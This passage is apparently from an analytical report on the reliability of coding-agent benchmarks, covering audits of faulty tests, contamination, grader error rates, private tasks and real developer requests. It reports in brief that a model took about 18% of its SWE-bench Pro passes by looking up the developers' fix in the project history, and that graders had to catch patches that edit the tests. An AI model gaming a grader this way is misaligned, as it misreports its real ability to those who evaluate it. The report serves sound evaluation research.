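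### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

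The 59% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were those that a model often failed. Tests that reject correct solutions are concentrated among such tasks because they make models fail. Across the whole benchmark, the audit establishes faults in 82 of 500 tasks, or about 16%. The 362 unaudited tasks may contain faults too. Tests that reject most correct solutions are unlikely there, because o3 solved those tasks consistently. But tests that accept wrong solutions make a task easier to pass, so an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

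In 49 of the audited tasks (35.5%), the tests required details of the developers' own fix. In 26 (18.8%), they checked behavior that was not in the instruction. The other seven flawed tasks had assorted faults.

One of the overly strict tests concerns Pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes and comes with the code checker Pylint. A user reported that Pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. For a parameter written as `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`. The developers happened to put part of their fix in a new function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it:

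```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions the name `get_annotation`. If a solution has no function with that name, Python stops at this line with an error and runs none of the tests in the file, so even a solution that draws every diagram correctly would fail. Jimenez and colleagues tried to remove such tasks when they built SWE-bench, but this one got past both their filter and OpenAI's reviewers in 2024.

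A task from SymPy, the algebra library, has tests that check behavior its instruction doesn't mention. The function `nthroot_mod` takes three numbers, a, n and p, and looks for every x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed x = 0 for a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, where both a and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0. A short check for this case is enough to fix the bug. However, the developers' pull request resolved three issues, and also made the function work when p is not a prime number. The benchmark's instruction contains only the x = 0 issue, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

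### SWE-bench Pro

The data company Scale AI designed SWE-bench Pro to avoid both contamination and vague instructions. Its public split has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licenses, hoping to deter companies from training on them. These licenses require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Experts also expanded the original issues, adding lists of requirements and the names of new functions. Details like these would probably have prevented the problem in the Pylint task.

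In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, the company describes its audit of the public split. An automatic filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could read the project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell a real gap in the instruction from one that a developer could fill by looking at nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
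- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. This review judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken. This percentage applies to the whole public split, because the filter had screened all of it. The figure excludes any faulty tasks among the 445 that the filter let through.

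The company sorted the faults into four types. The table's examples of the last three come from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which describes Scale AI's later repair of the benchmark.

| Fault | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Pylint: the tests import a function whose name is not in the issue | correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified instruction | A security scanner: the test expects the app name `Sample`, but a reasonable reading of the instruction gives `Sample.app` | correct solutions fail |
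| Low-coverage tests | A new cache: the tests check only its error cases, so a cache that stores nothing passes | incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading instruction | A web application: the instruction announces one type of input and the test supplies another | solutions that follow the instruction fail |

The engineers and the agents agreed on the type of fault in 74% of cases. They differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

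### How models pass faulty tasks

Scores on the public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% fails 144 of the 731 tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model would still have passed 56 of the 200 tasks that the agents' review judged broken, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken.

Low-coverage tests explain some of this, because they are easy to pass. The agents judged them the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 69. If those tasks are excluded, the model still passed at least 26 (by the agents' judgments) or 36 (by the engineers') whose faults should have made correct solutions fail.

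The model may have guessed what the tests required, since nearby code often suggests a suitable name or error message. Reviewers can call a task broken because some correct solutions would fail, even if others would pass. The reviewers may also have misjudged some tasks, or the model may have remembered the developers' fix from its training data. Some test environments also left answers where the model could find them, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

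The argument depends on which score one uses. Wombatech, a site that compares model prices and scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness. In June 2026, the best score with Scale AI's common harness was 59.1%. A model with that score fails 299 tasks, so it could have failed all the broken ones.

If the top SWE-bench Verified score of 97.0% covers all 500 tasks, the system failed 15 and so passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's reviewers had found faults. OpenAI had called these faults severe enough to make a task "extremely difficult or impossible" for even the best model or person. Either many of the faults were less severe than that, or the newer models had information that was not in the instructions.

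### Faulty tests reward memory

In the Django task that requires a parameter named `edit_only`, a good programmer could easily add the same feature under another name, such as `allow_new`, and fail. GPT-5.2 recalled the expected name from Django's release notes. The grader therefore favors models that remember the fix over models that solve the task correctly without having seen it.

When a grader checks a requirement that the task doesn't state, memory affects the score more than it would in a sound benchmark. Hardly any model can meet such a requirement without having seen the task in training, so memory can turn an almost certain failure into a pass.

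Suppose two models are equally good at programming. Each solves 90% of the 418 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with no established fault and, by guessing, 10% of the 82 faulty ones, so both score 76.9%. If one of them has memorized the missing details for half of the faulty tasks and solves 90% of that half, its score rises to 83.4%, although it is no better at programming. That gap is slightly larger than the six-point improvement that preceded OpenAI's audit. Faulty tests can therefore lower some models' scores more than others and make a ranking wrong.

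Passing such a task does not prove that the model remembered the answer. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) proposes asking models for the unstated details from the issue alone, then again with access to the project's code. A model that can supply a detail only with the code has probably inferred it. If it can supply the detail from the issue alone, and models released before the fix cannot, it more likely remembered it.

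### Auditing every task with language models

Aggarwal and Hu also looked for overly strict tests in all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and all 731 public tasks of Pro. They gave each task's instruction and tests to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix that a competent developer could reasonably write from the instruction. They flagged a task only if both models answered no.

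One of the flagged tasks involves a Django date field that crashed when someone entered a very large year. The only requirement in the issue is that the field should not crash, but the test passes only if the field returns exactly `0-0-0`. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does with other invalid dates, would fail the test.

The researchers measured the judges' errors on tasks that earlier human reviews had labelled. Together, the two models flagged 89% of the tasks known to have overly strict tests and 4% of those known to be fine. These were clear cases, so the judges probably make more mistakes on borderline ones. Overall, they flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in Pro (35%). The Verified figure exceeds the 16% that OpenAI's audit established, which is plausible because OpenAI reviewed only 138 tasks.

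The 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. The gap could arise because the flagged tasks are harder, so the researchers also checked whether the failed solutions were correct. They had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests to remove only the requirements missing from the task descriptions. Each rewritten test still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the gold patch. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

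Not all of those patches were correct, because loosening any test makes it easier to pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of comparable patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, where the patches the researchers inspected usually missed part of the bug. The gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many flagged tests reject correct work. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 systems would gain 33 to 60 tasks, which the researchers treat as an upper limit.

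*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter rule to SWE-Gym, a set of mined tasks for training models. Its auditors, also language models, had to write an alternative fix and show by running it that the tests rejected it. They judged the tests too strict in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%. Running the code proves that the tests reject the alternative, but whether the alternative is a reasonable solution is still a judgment, and two families of models disagreed on it in 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

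### Tests that accept wrong solutions

Finding low-coverage tests requires someone to examine solutions that passed. *UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified, corrected the program that reads the test results, and found 169 patches that had wrongly passed. The corrections changed 11 of 45 places on the leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests of 251 of the 500 tasks, compared with ten in *UTBoost*. But the new tests for 53 tasks were too strict because they were tailored too closely to the gold patch, and they had to be corrected.

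*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by basing each new test on the instruction. An AI agent splits the instruction into separate requirements, looks for any that a passing solution may violate, and writes tests for them. It keeps a test only if the gold patch passes it and that solution fails it. Another agent then checks, without using the gold patch as a guide, whether the instruction requires the tested behavior.

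With this method, the researchers rejected 7.6% of 805 passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% of 751 on Pro. These are shares of solutions, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate that 4.1% or 9.4% of Pro's tasks have low-coverage tests. Generally good tests can also miss an unusual error in one solution. Even so, the difference on Pro suggests OpenAI's audit, which relied partly on models' failed attempts, missed many weak tests.

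### Datacurve's audit and the dispute over DeepSWE

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, the company Datacurve published an audit of SWE-bench Pro. Datacurve also makes DeepSWE, a rival benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch, so it stood to gain if Pro looked bad. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each solution did what the instruction asked. According to Noqta, the comparison covered 789 attempts on Pro and 735 on DeepSWE. VentureBeat reported these error rates:

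| Grader error | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions rejected | 24% | 1.1% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 8.5% | 0.3% |

If Pro's rates are right and apply equally to all models, they shrink the differences between strong and weak ones. Let q be the share of a model's solutions that are correct, r the share of correct solutions that the grader rejects, and w the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

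score = q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × w.

If a grader rejects 24% of correct solutions (r = 0.24) and accepts 8.5% of wrong ones (w = 0.085), a model that is right 90% of the time scores about 69%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores about 42%. These errors shrink the gap between the models from 40 points to about 27.

The rates for Pro are uncertain because they come from only 30 tasks. Attempts at the same task often succeed or fail together, since one bad test can reject every correct solution. In the worst case, the 789 attempts give no more information than 30 independent ones, and the 24% rate has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76 / 30) ≈ 8 points. The result is therefore consistent with OpenAI's later findings but cannot confirm them precisely.

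DeepSWE's very low rates are harder to accept. Yao and colleagues rejected 1,240 of the 2,848 passing DeepSWE solutions they examined (43.5%). One task is to add a feature to a small programming language so that programs can replace the items of a list in reverse order. In the official tests, the new values always come from a separate list. One passing solution copied the values one at a time, which fails when the new values come from the list being changed. Reversing [1, 2, 3] this way gives [1, 2, 1], because the solution overwrites the 3 before copying it. Yao and colleagues count this as a violation of the instruction, but a reviewer who asks only whether the feature broadly works might well accept it.

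Different standards probably explain part of the conflict. Datacurve's judge assessed whether a solution did what the task asked, whereas TestJack searches for any requirement that the solution breaks. TestJack's results also vary with the procedure. A version that reuses tests from one solution on all the others for the same task rejected 64% of the DeepSWE solutions, and the full version agreed with only about half of those rejections. But even if half of the full version's rejections were unreasonable, more than a fifth of the passing solutions would still be wrong, so Datacurve's 0.3% is probably much too low.

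A simpler check, which needs no opinion about what a task requires, is to run a benchmark's reference solutions through its own graders. The blogger kimjune011 (2026) did this for all 113 DeepSWE tasks in *Auditing DeepSWE*. At first every solution failed because a component was missing from the blogger's setup. After that was fixed, four still failed, even when run alone. The cause could be a faulty task, a test that gives varying results, or software that had changed since Datacurve prepared the task. The check took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, so benchmark developers have little reason to skip it before publication.

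Anyone who runs a benchmark on different machines should repeat the check. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI uses only 484 of that benchmark's 500 tasks because of problems with the rest. Leaving out the problem tasks can have very little effect on scores; GPT-5 Mini's result changes from 59.9% to 59.8%.

### Repairs and disagreements

Scale AI later repaired Pro's public split. Dan and colleagues used AI agents to flag suspect tasks in several rounds. In the last round, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the flags on 200 tasks were justified. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, 26 of which the agents had flagged because the instruction gave away the solution. Auditors evidently find it hard to agree on when an instruction is detailed enough to do that.

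When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch tried to solve the task from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A passing solution is better evidence that the instruction is adequate than another reviewer's opinion, although it does not show that every correct solution would pass. The engineers did not loosen tests to fit an instruction, and they discarded tasks whose main fault was in the tests.

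The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the benchmark. But many of the repairs were technical, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the project's full test suite. Faults in what the instruction states or the tests check affected 212 tasks, or 29%, close to OpenAI's estimate. The reported share of "broken" tasks can therefore more than double depending on what the auditors count. The two audits may also have flagged different tasks despite their similar totals. For example, Dan and colleagues classed 34 tasks as having insufficient tests, about half as many as OpenAI's engineers did.

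On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the weakest of eleven systems scored 87.2%. Better models and the removal of 89 tasks explain some of the rise, but the repairs clearly contributed too. Every system the team had tested on the old version failed the security scanner task because none produced the name `Sample`. After the instruction was changed to state how to shorten the name, all five systems in a follow-up test solved the task.

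Readers can't see such changes in a single score. Ganhotra argues that a leaderboard should publish an audit trail with its scores: the results of audits, the unstated requirements that the tests assume, the checks for leaked answers, and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Readers could then see whether a model also leads on sound tasks or only on those with unstated requirements.

Repairing the graders does not remove contamination. The code fixes in the repaired Pro were public before the models were trained, so a model may still remember them, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge. Audits of Pro and SWE-bench Verified also keep finding that graders are faulty because project developers write tests to check their own fix, not to judge every possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

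## Benchmarks with tasks written from scratch or kept private

Benchmark makers can write new tasks, so that no solution is public when testing starts, and keep tasks private, so that nobody can train on them later. Several companies were already writing their own tasks when OpenAI called for new benchmarks in July 2026. DeepSWE, released that May, uses tasks written from scratch, all of them public. ExpertCrowd-SWE, from November, also uses tasks written from scratch, but most of them are private.

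### DeepSWE

Datacurve, which builds training data for AI models, made the DeepSWE benchmark. Epoch AI says the benchmark has 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 active open-source repositories, and that none of the solutions has been added to those projects. The tasks use TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go, according to *DeepSWE*, a conference talk by one of Datacurve's engineers (Shi, 2026). The median repository has one task, so familiarity with a single project helps a model very little. In SWE-bench, by contrast, more than a third of the tasks come from Django.

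Datacurve collects the tasks on a platform where programmers compete for bounties. Many of them maintain the projects they write tasks for, which helps them judge whether a team would want a given change. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes a task for ABS, a small programming language. The model has to extend the language so that programs can use `value[start:end:step]`. With a step of 2, a program would get every second item of a list.

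Each grader is written from the task description and tests only behavior that a user of the software could observe. Shi's example is a function that runs code supplied by the caller. The tests pass it some code that finishes at once and some that finishes later, and check that it waits for both. They don't refer to any internal helper function, so they avoid the fault in the Pylint task, where the tests import a name that the issue doesn't contain.

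According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, DeepSWE's instructions average 2,158 characters, compared with 4,614 for SWE-bench Pro, but its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120. SWE-bench Pro's test environments contained each project's full history, including the fix, and in Datacurve's sample Claude Opus 4.7 got about 18% of its passes by looking up the fix there. Datacurve removed this shortcut from DeepSWE by including only the starting version of each project.

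At launch, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0%. The same models were within about 30 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro, where Haiku had scored 39%. VentureBeat suggests that easier and possibly contaminated tasks had inflated the scores of models like Haiku. But longer tasks also give a weak model more chances to make a mistake, so Haiku could have scored 0% even if SWE-bench Pro was not contaminated.

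The wide spread at the top had disappeared by early October 2026, when four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, a difference of about one task out of 113. The models may have become equally good at this kind of work, or the tasks they still fail may be faulty. Models trained since May may also have learned from the tasks and reference solutions, which Datacurve published. The MaxxBench experiment, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16 points lower on altered DeepSWE tasks, fits that explanation, though the alterations may have made the tasks harder.

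### How engineers built ExpertCrowd-SWE

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites the narrow gap between the top scores on DeepSWE as a reason for making another benchmark. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelancers, wrote the new benchmark's 100 tasks, which cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median instruction has 148 words, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines.

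An author first submits a draft with the exact version of the codebase, an instruction written like a work ticket, and a grading plan. A reviewer must approve the draft before the author builds anything, and rejects it if the ticket specifies how to make the change or if the author has not solved the problem.

Authors can propose a change to a public project they know well, take up an old unresolved issue, add their own code to a copy of a project, or use a codebase they own. They must not use an employer's or client's code, or base a task on a bug that someone has already fixed in public. In the final set, 98 tasks are new changes to unmodified public projects, one first adds about 250 lines to a public project, and one uses an author's own payments software.

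The team also compared the tasks with 499,647 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. This search would miss similar changes in projects outside those datasets. A project may resolve an old issue itself after the benchmark comes out, so the team watches the projects for changes that overlap with its reference solutions.

After approval, the author builds the task and writes the reference solution and a grader made up of separate criteria. The team's software then runs the grader and rejects the task unless the reference solution scores exactly 1 and both the untouched code and a version with only an added comment score 0. The author also has Claude Opus 5 attempt the task five times. If all five attempts fail, someone has to check whether the task is hard or the grader is broken.

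These checks show that the grader accepts one correct solution and gives no credit for doing nothing, but not that it accepts other correct solutions. The team also used control patches, which are prepared solutions whose result is known in advance. In 35 of the 100 tasks, the grader had to accept an alternative correct solution. The other 65 had no such patch to reveal an overly strict grader. In 30 tasks, the grader had to reject a patch that cheats, for example by editing the tests, and in 42 it had to give a low score to a lazy patch or one that does nothing.

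Untouched code must fail every criterion, but it would pass a pass-to-pass test, which checks that an existing feature still works, so such a test cannot be a criterion by itself. Authors can make it a gate, a condition that a solution must meet to score anything, but only 14 tasks have gates. In the other 86, the grader detects a broken feature only if the author built that check into a criterion for the new behavior.

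### Partial credit

Unlike SWE-bench, ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. Each criterion has a weight w and receives a score c between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The author can mark a criterion as a blocker, which caps the total at a value κ if the solution fails it. The score for one attempt is

- 0, if any gate fails;
- min(Σ w·c, κ), if all gates pass but a blocker fails;
- Σ w·c, otherwise.

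Suppose a task is to let users cancel jobs in a queue. The grader gives 0.5 for removing a waiting job, 0.3 for stopping a running one and 0.2 for leaving other users' jobs alone. A solution that meets the first two criteria but fails the third scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If the third criterion is a blocker that caps the score at 0.6, the solution scores 0.6. If it also edits the project's own tests and a gate forbids this, it scores 0.

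A gate can affect a task's score more than everything else in the task. On a task about canceling jobs in the software library Asynq, Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Across the benchmark, gates and blockers lowered each model's score by 1.1 to 3.7 points and did not change the models' ranking.

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks with full credit on all five attempts |
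|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 0 |

The first column of scores is not comparable with scores from SWE-bench or DeepSWE. The closest equivalent to those scores is the share of attempts with full credit, which is 26.6% for the leading model. Partial credit distinguishes between weaker models that almost never finish a task, but it depends on weights that each author chose, and a solution that scores 0.7 may be useless until a person completes it.

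Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 3.6 points over GPT-6 Astra is small enough to be due to chance. It also depends on how the researchers treated attempts that ran out of steps or output. They discarded and reran these attempts, 27 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and never for GPT-6 Astra. If all 27 had counted as zero, Opus 5.5's average would have been about 67.3 × 500/527 = 63.9%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's. That is the worst case, since some might have earned partial credit. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE counts an attempt that runs out of time as a failure.

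### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current models. This makes sense for ranking strong models, since a task that every model solves can't distinguish between them. But it makes the scores a poor guide to how often a model would succeed at an engineer's ordinary work, most of which isn't selected for difficulty.

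Choosing hard tasks can also favor some models over others. Suppose two equally good models each solve 100 of 200 candidate tasks, and which tasks one solves is independent of which the other solves. If the benchmark's makers keep only the 100 tasks that the first model failed, the second will solve about 50 of them, while the first will solve none, or only a few if its results vary between attempts. Vrdoljak and colleagues do not give their selection rule or name the models they used for it. Their trial runs used Claude Opus 5, which could have put related Claude models at a disadvantage, but Claude Opus 5.5 came first.

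Selecting tasks that models fail also tends to select faulty ones, as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. ExpertCrowd-SWE's checks rule out tasks that have no solution, but not tasks whose grader requires something the ticket leaves out. On the hardest task, an addition to the CirC compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. The task may be that hard, but such similar scores from such different models are a good reason to check the grader.

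The small number of task writers also limits what the results show. Thirty-nine engineers contributed to the benchmark, but only 17 wrote the final 100 tasks, an average of about six each. Tasks by the same engineer are likely to be similar in how the ticket is written, what the engineer considered important and perhaps what the graders miss. All the task writers applied to work on compilers, back-end systems, databases or the running of servers. None of these areas covers mobile apps or web pages, so the results are a poor guide to how well a model builds them.

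*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks written by experts often contain unstated assumptions, incomplete descriptions of the environment and brittle grading. DeepSWE's graders are an example if Yao and colleagues are even partly right that these graders accept incomplete solutions. Authors who write a grader specifically for a task can avoid the main weakness of mined tests, but they still need to run it on other people's solutions to find out whether it works.

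### Public, held-out and commercial tasks

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks in three parts, two of which are private in different ways. The public split has 731 tasks. The held-out split has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. Scale AI keeps these tasks back to check later whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones. The commercial split has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, most of them from startups. Scale AI publishes scores on the commercial tasks but not the code.

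All three splits consist of mined tasks, so the solutions to the held-out tasks are in the public history of open-source projects. Only the choice of tasks, the rewritten instructions and the selected tests are secret, and a model's training data may still include the fixes.

| Tasks | Instructions and tests | Solutions | Surrounding code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public | public | public | public |
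| SWE-bench Pro, held-out | private | public | public |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial | private | private | private |
| DeepSWE | public | public since release | public |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, 76 held-out tasks | private | private | public |
| Real-SWE | mostly private | private | private |

In 2025, the best score was 23.3% on Pro's public split and 17.8% on its commercial split. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of company code. The models' familiarity with the public projects could also have produced it, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Even a small gap would not have ruled out an effect from training on public tasks, because such training can also raise scores on private tasks of the same kind.

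Comparing scores on public and held-out tasks works best if the benchmark's makers split one pool of tasks at random. ExpertCrowd-SWE has 24 public tasks and 76 held-out ones, and Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 50 of each. If a new model does much better than older ones on the public tasks but not on the held-out ones, it was probably trained on the public tasks. With only 24 public tasks, the advantage would have to be large to be sure of this.

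### New tasks in familiar code

Almost all of ExpertCrowd-SWE's tasks involve public code. Vrdoljak and colleagues used recent versions of the projects, 82 of them from August or September 2026, but much of the code in an established project is older. They accept that models have probably trained on it, so the benchmark tests whether a model can solve a new problem in code it may have seen before.

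How much this matters depends on what the model remembers. Evtikhiev reports on the JetBrains blog that models trained on particular benchmark tasks improved dramatically on those tasks but often not on slightly different ones in the same codebase. Memorized fixes may therefore help a model little on a newly written task. Chen and colleagues' experiment with renamed code suggests that general knowledge of a project is more useful. A model will therefore probably do somewhat worse on a company's private code than on a newly written task in a famous project.

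Private codebases remove that advantage. Specific Labs licensed the code for Real-SWE from companies and took its tasks from work that those companies' engineers do. In one task, a billing service has stopped adding tax to its invoices, and the model has to repair it for businesses that set their own tax rate, businesses that need an outside tax service to calculate the tax on each invoice, and businesses that collect no tax. A model could not have learned from public code how this company's code handles these cases.

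Claude Fable 5.1 scored 38.8% on Real-SWE and GPT-6 Astra 33.8%, but on ExpertCrowd-SWE, GPT-6 Astra was 17 points ahead. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and it ran these two models in different harnesses, so the reversal could easily have causes other than GPT-6 Astra relying more on familiar code.

### What secrecy hides

OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro's public split because it could read the tasks. The other 1,134 tasks came from a similar process and presumably have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check. Raghavendra and colleagues also withhold the detailed manual that experts used to write the tasks for SWE Atlas, because it contains proprietary procedures.

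AI companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to assess. Ganhotra gives several examples. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reports 73.1% on its Expert-SWE benchmark, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but doesn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, led the announcement of its Composer 2.5 model with scores on its own CursorBench. These may be excellent tests of the work each company cares about, but readers cannot rule out that the company chose tasks that suit its model or trained the model on similar ones.

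Ganhotra wants any published score to come with an audit trail, even if the benchmark is internal. The trail would include which tasks the makers removed and how much uncertainty remains. OpenAI's audits would only partly meet this standard, because OpenAI published the share of faulty tasks but not the verdict on each task. Others therefore can't recalculate a model's score with the faulty tasks excluded.

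Most of this information can be public while the tasks stay private. A company can disclose how many tasks it has, who wrote them, how many graders it tested with alternative solutions and how each model did on each numbered task. Readers still have to trust the company's account. An outside auditor who reads the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would help, and so would publishing tasks once the company has replaced them.

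Publishing a sample also lets outsiders do some checking. If ExpertCrowd-SWE's 24 public tasks were a random draw from the 100, and auditors found no faults in them, the benchmark would be unlikely to have many faulty tasks. If 11 of the 100 were faulty, there would be only about a 4% chance that a random 24 included none of them. But Vrdoljak and colleagues do not state how they chose the 24, and if a company publishes its best tasks, auditing them reveals little about the rest.

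### Canary strings, passwords and repeated testing

Benchmark makers who publish their tasks can still try to keep them out of training data by putting a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every file. AI developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Outsiders can ask a model to complete the string. If it can, it has almost certainly trained on some file that contained the string, though not necessarily on every task.

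A canary string works only if developers look for it and people who copy the tasks leave it in. Someone who pastes a task into a blog post will probably copy the instruction and the code but not the string. Benchmark makers can also put the tasks in a locked archive and publish the password next to it. This stops web crawlers, but not a person who unpacks the files and posts them elsewhere. Neither method protects the solution to a mined task, because the project's own history also contains the fix, without a canary string or a password.

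Testing a closed model exposes even held-out tasks to its developer. The model runs on the developer's computers, so each attempt sends the developer the instruction and whatever code the model reads. ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps the reference solution and the grader in a folder that the model cannot open, so these should stay secret. But a developer that kept records of the attempts could have its own engineers solve the tasks and then train on their solutions. A contract can forbid this, though the benchmark's makers would find it hard to verify compliance. With open-weight models, the makers can avoid the problem by running the tests on their own machines.

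Repeated testing can inflate a score even if nobody sees the tasks. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model to a private benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. If chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of about three points, the best of the ten will on average score 1.54 × 3 ≈ 4.6 points above its true level. The factor 1.54 is the average maximum of ten independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The inflation grows with the number of versions. Benchmark makers can limit it by allowing each developer only a few submissions, or by testing the chosen version on a fresh set of tasks.

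## How benchmark tasks differ from what developers ask for and accept

The instruction in a benchmark task is often a detailed issue report, and a patch succeeds if it passes the tests. In everyday work, a developer may type one sentence into a chat window, and whoever maintains the code decides whether to keep the result. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers have studied recorded requests and asked maintainers to review patches that had passed the tests.

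### What developers type

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions in which developers worked with AI coding agents on public GitHub projects. The developers had installed a tool from Entire.io that records each session and links it to the code they then save to the project. By September 2026 the collection held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects.

Of these developers' 229,000 prompts, 18.2% asked the agent to explain existing code and 12.6% concerned git, the program that keeps a project's history. Writing new code and debugging, which most coding benchmarks test, accounted for 12.1% each.

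In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared an early version of this collection with the instructions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They took the first request of each session, kept 718 that asked for a bug fix or a feature, and had GPT-5.4 label the information in each one. In 88% of these requests, developers described only the problem or the feature they wanted, with at most a stray detail such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark instructions contained so little information. Most of the real requests (87%) were casual in style, while most of the benchmark instructions (94%) were formal.

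| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: what should happen instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and system | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Features: why the user wants it | 8.9% | 96.1% |

These percentages describe requests that people wrote themselves. Kim and colleagues started with 1,589 requests and removed 871, including 523 plans that the coding agent Claude Code had written. Removing these plans makes sense in a study of how people write, but they made up about a third of the original requests and may be far more detailed than anything a developer would type.

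### The same task with less information

To measure the effect of sparse requests, Kim and colleagues built 381 task families from the two benchmarks. The versions of a task in each family share the same codebase, tests and gold patch, and differ only in their instructions. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of the original instruction by the kind of information they contained. The researchers could then leave out one kind, or have the model rewrite the rest in a casual style.

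One family comes from Sphinx, a documentation generator. The full instruction describes the bug, how to reproduce it, what should happen instead, the software involved and some further context. The short version is "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by a one-line warning about the term "mysql". A model that gets only the short version has to decide whether MySQL and mysql should be two glossary entries or one.

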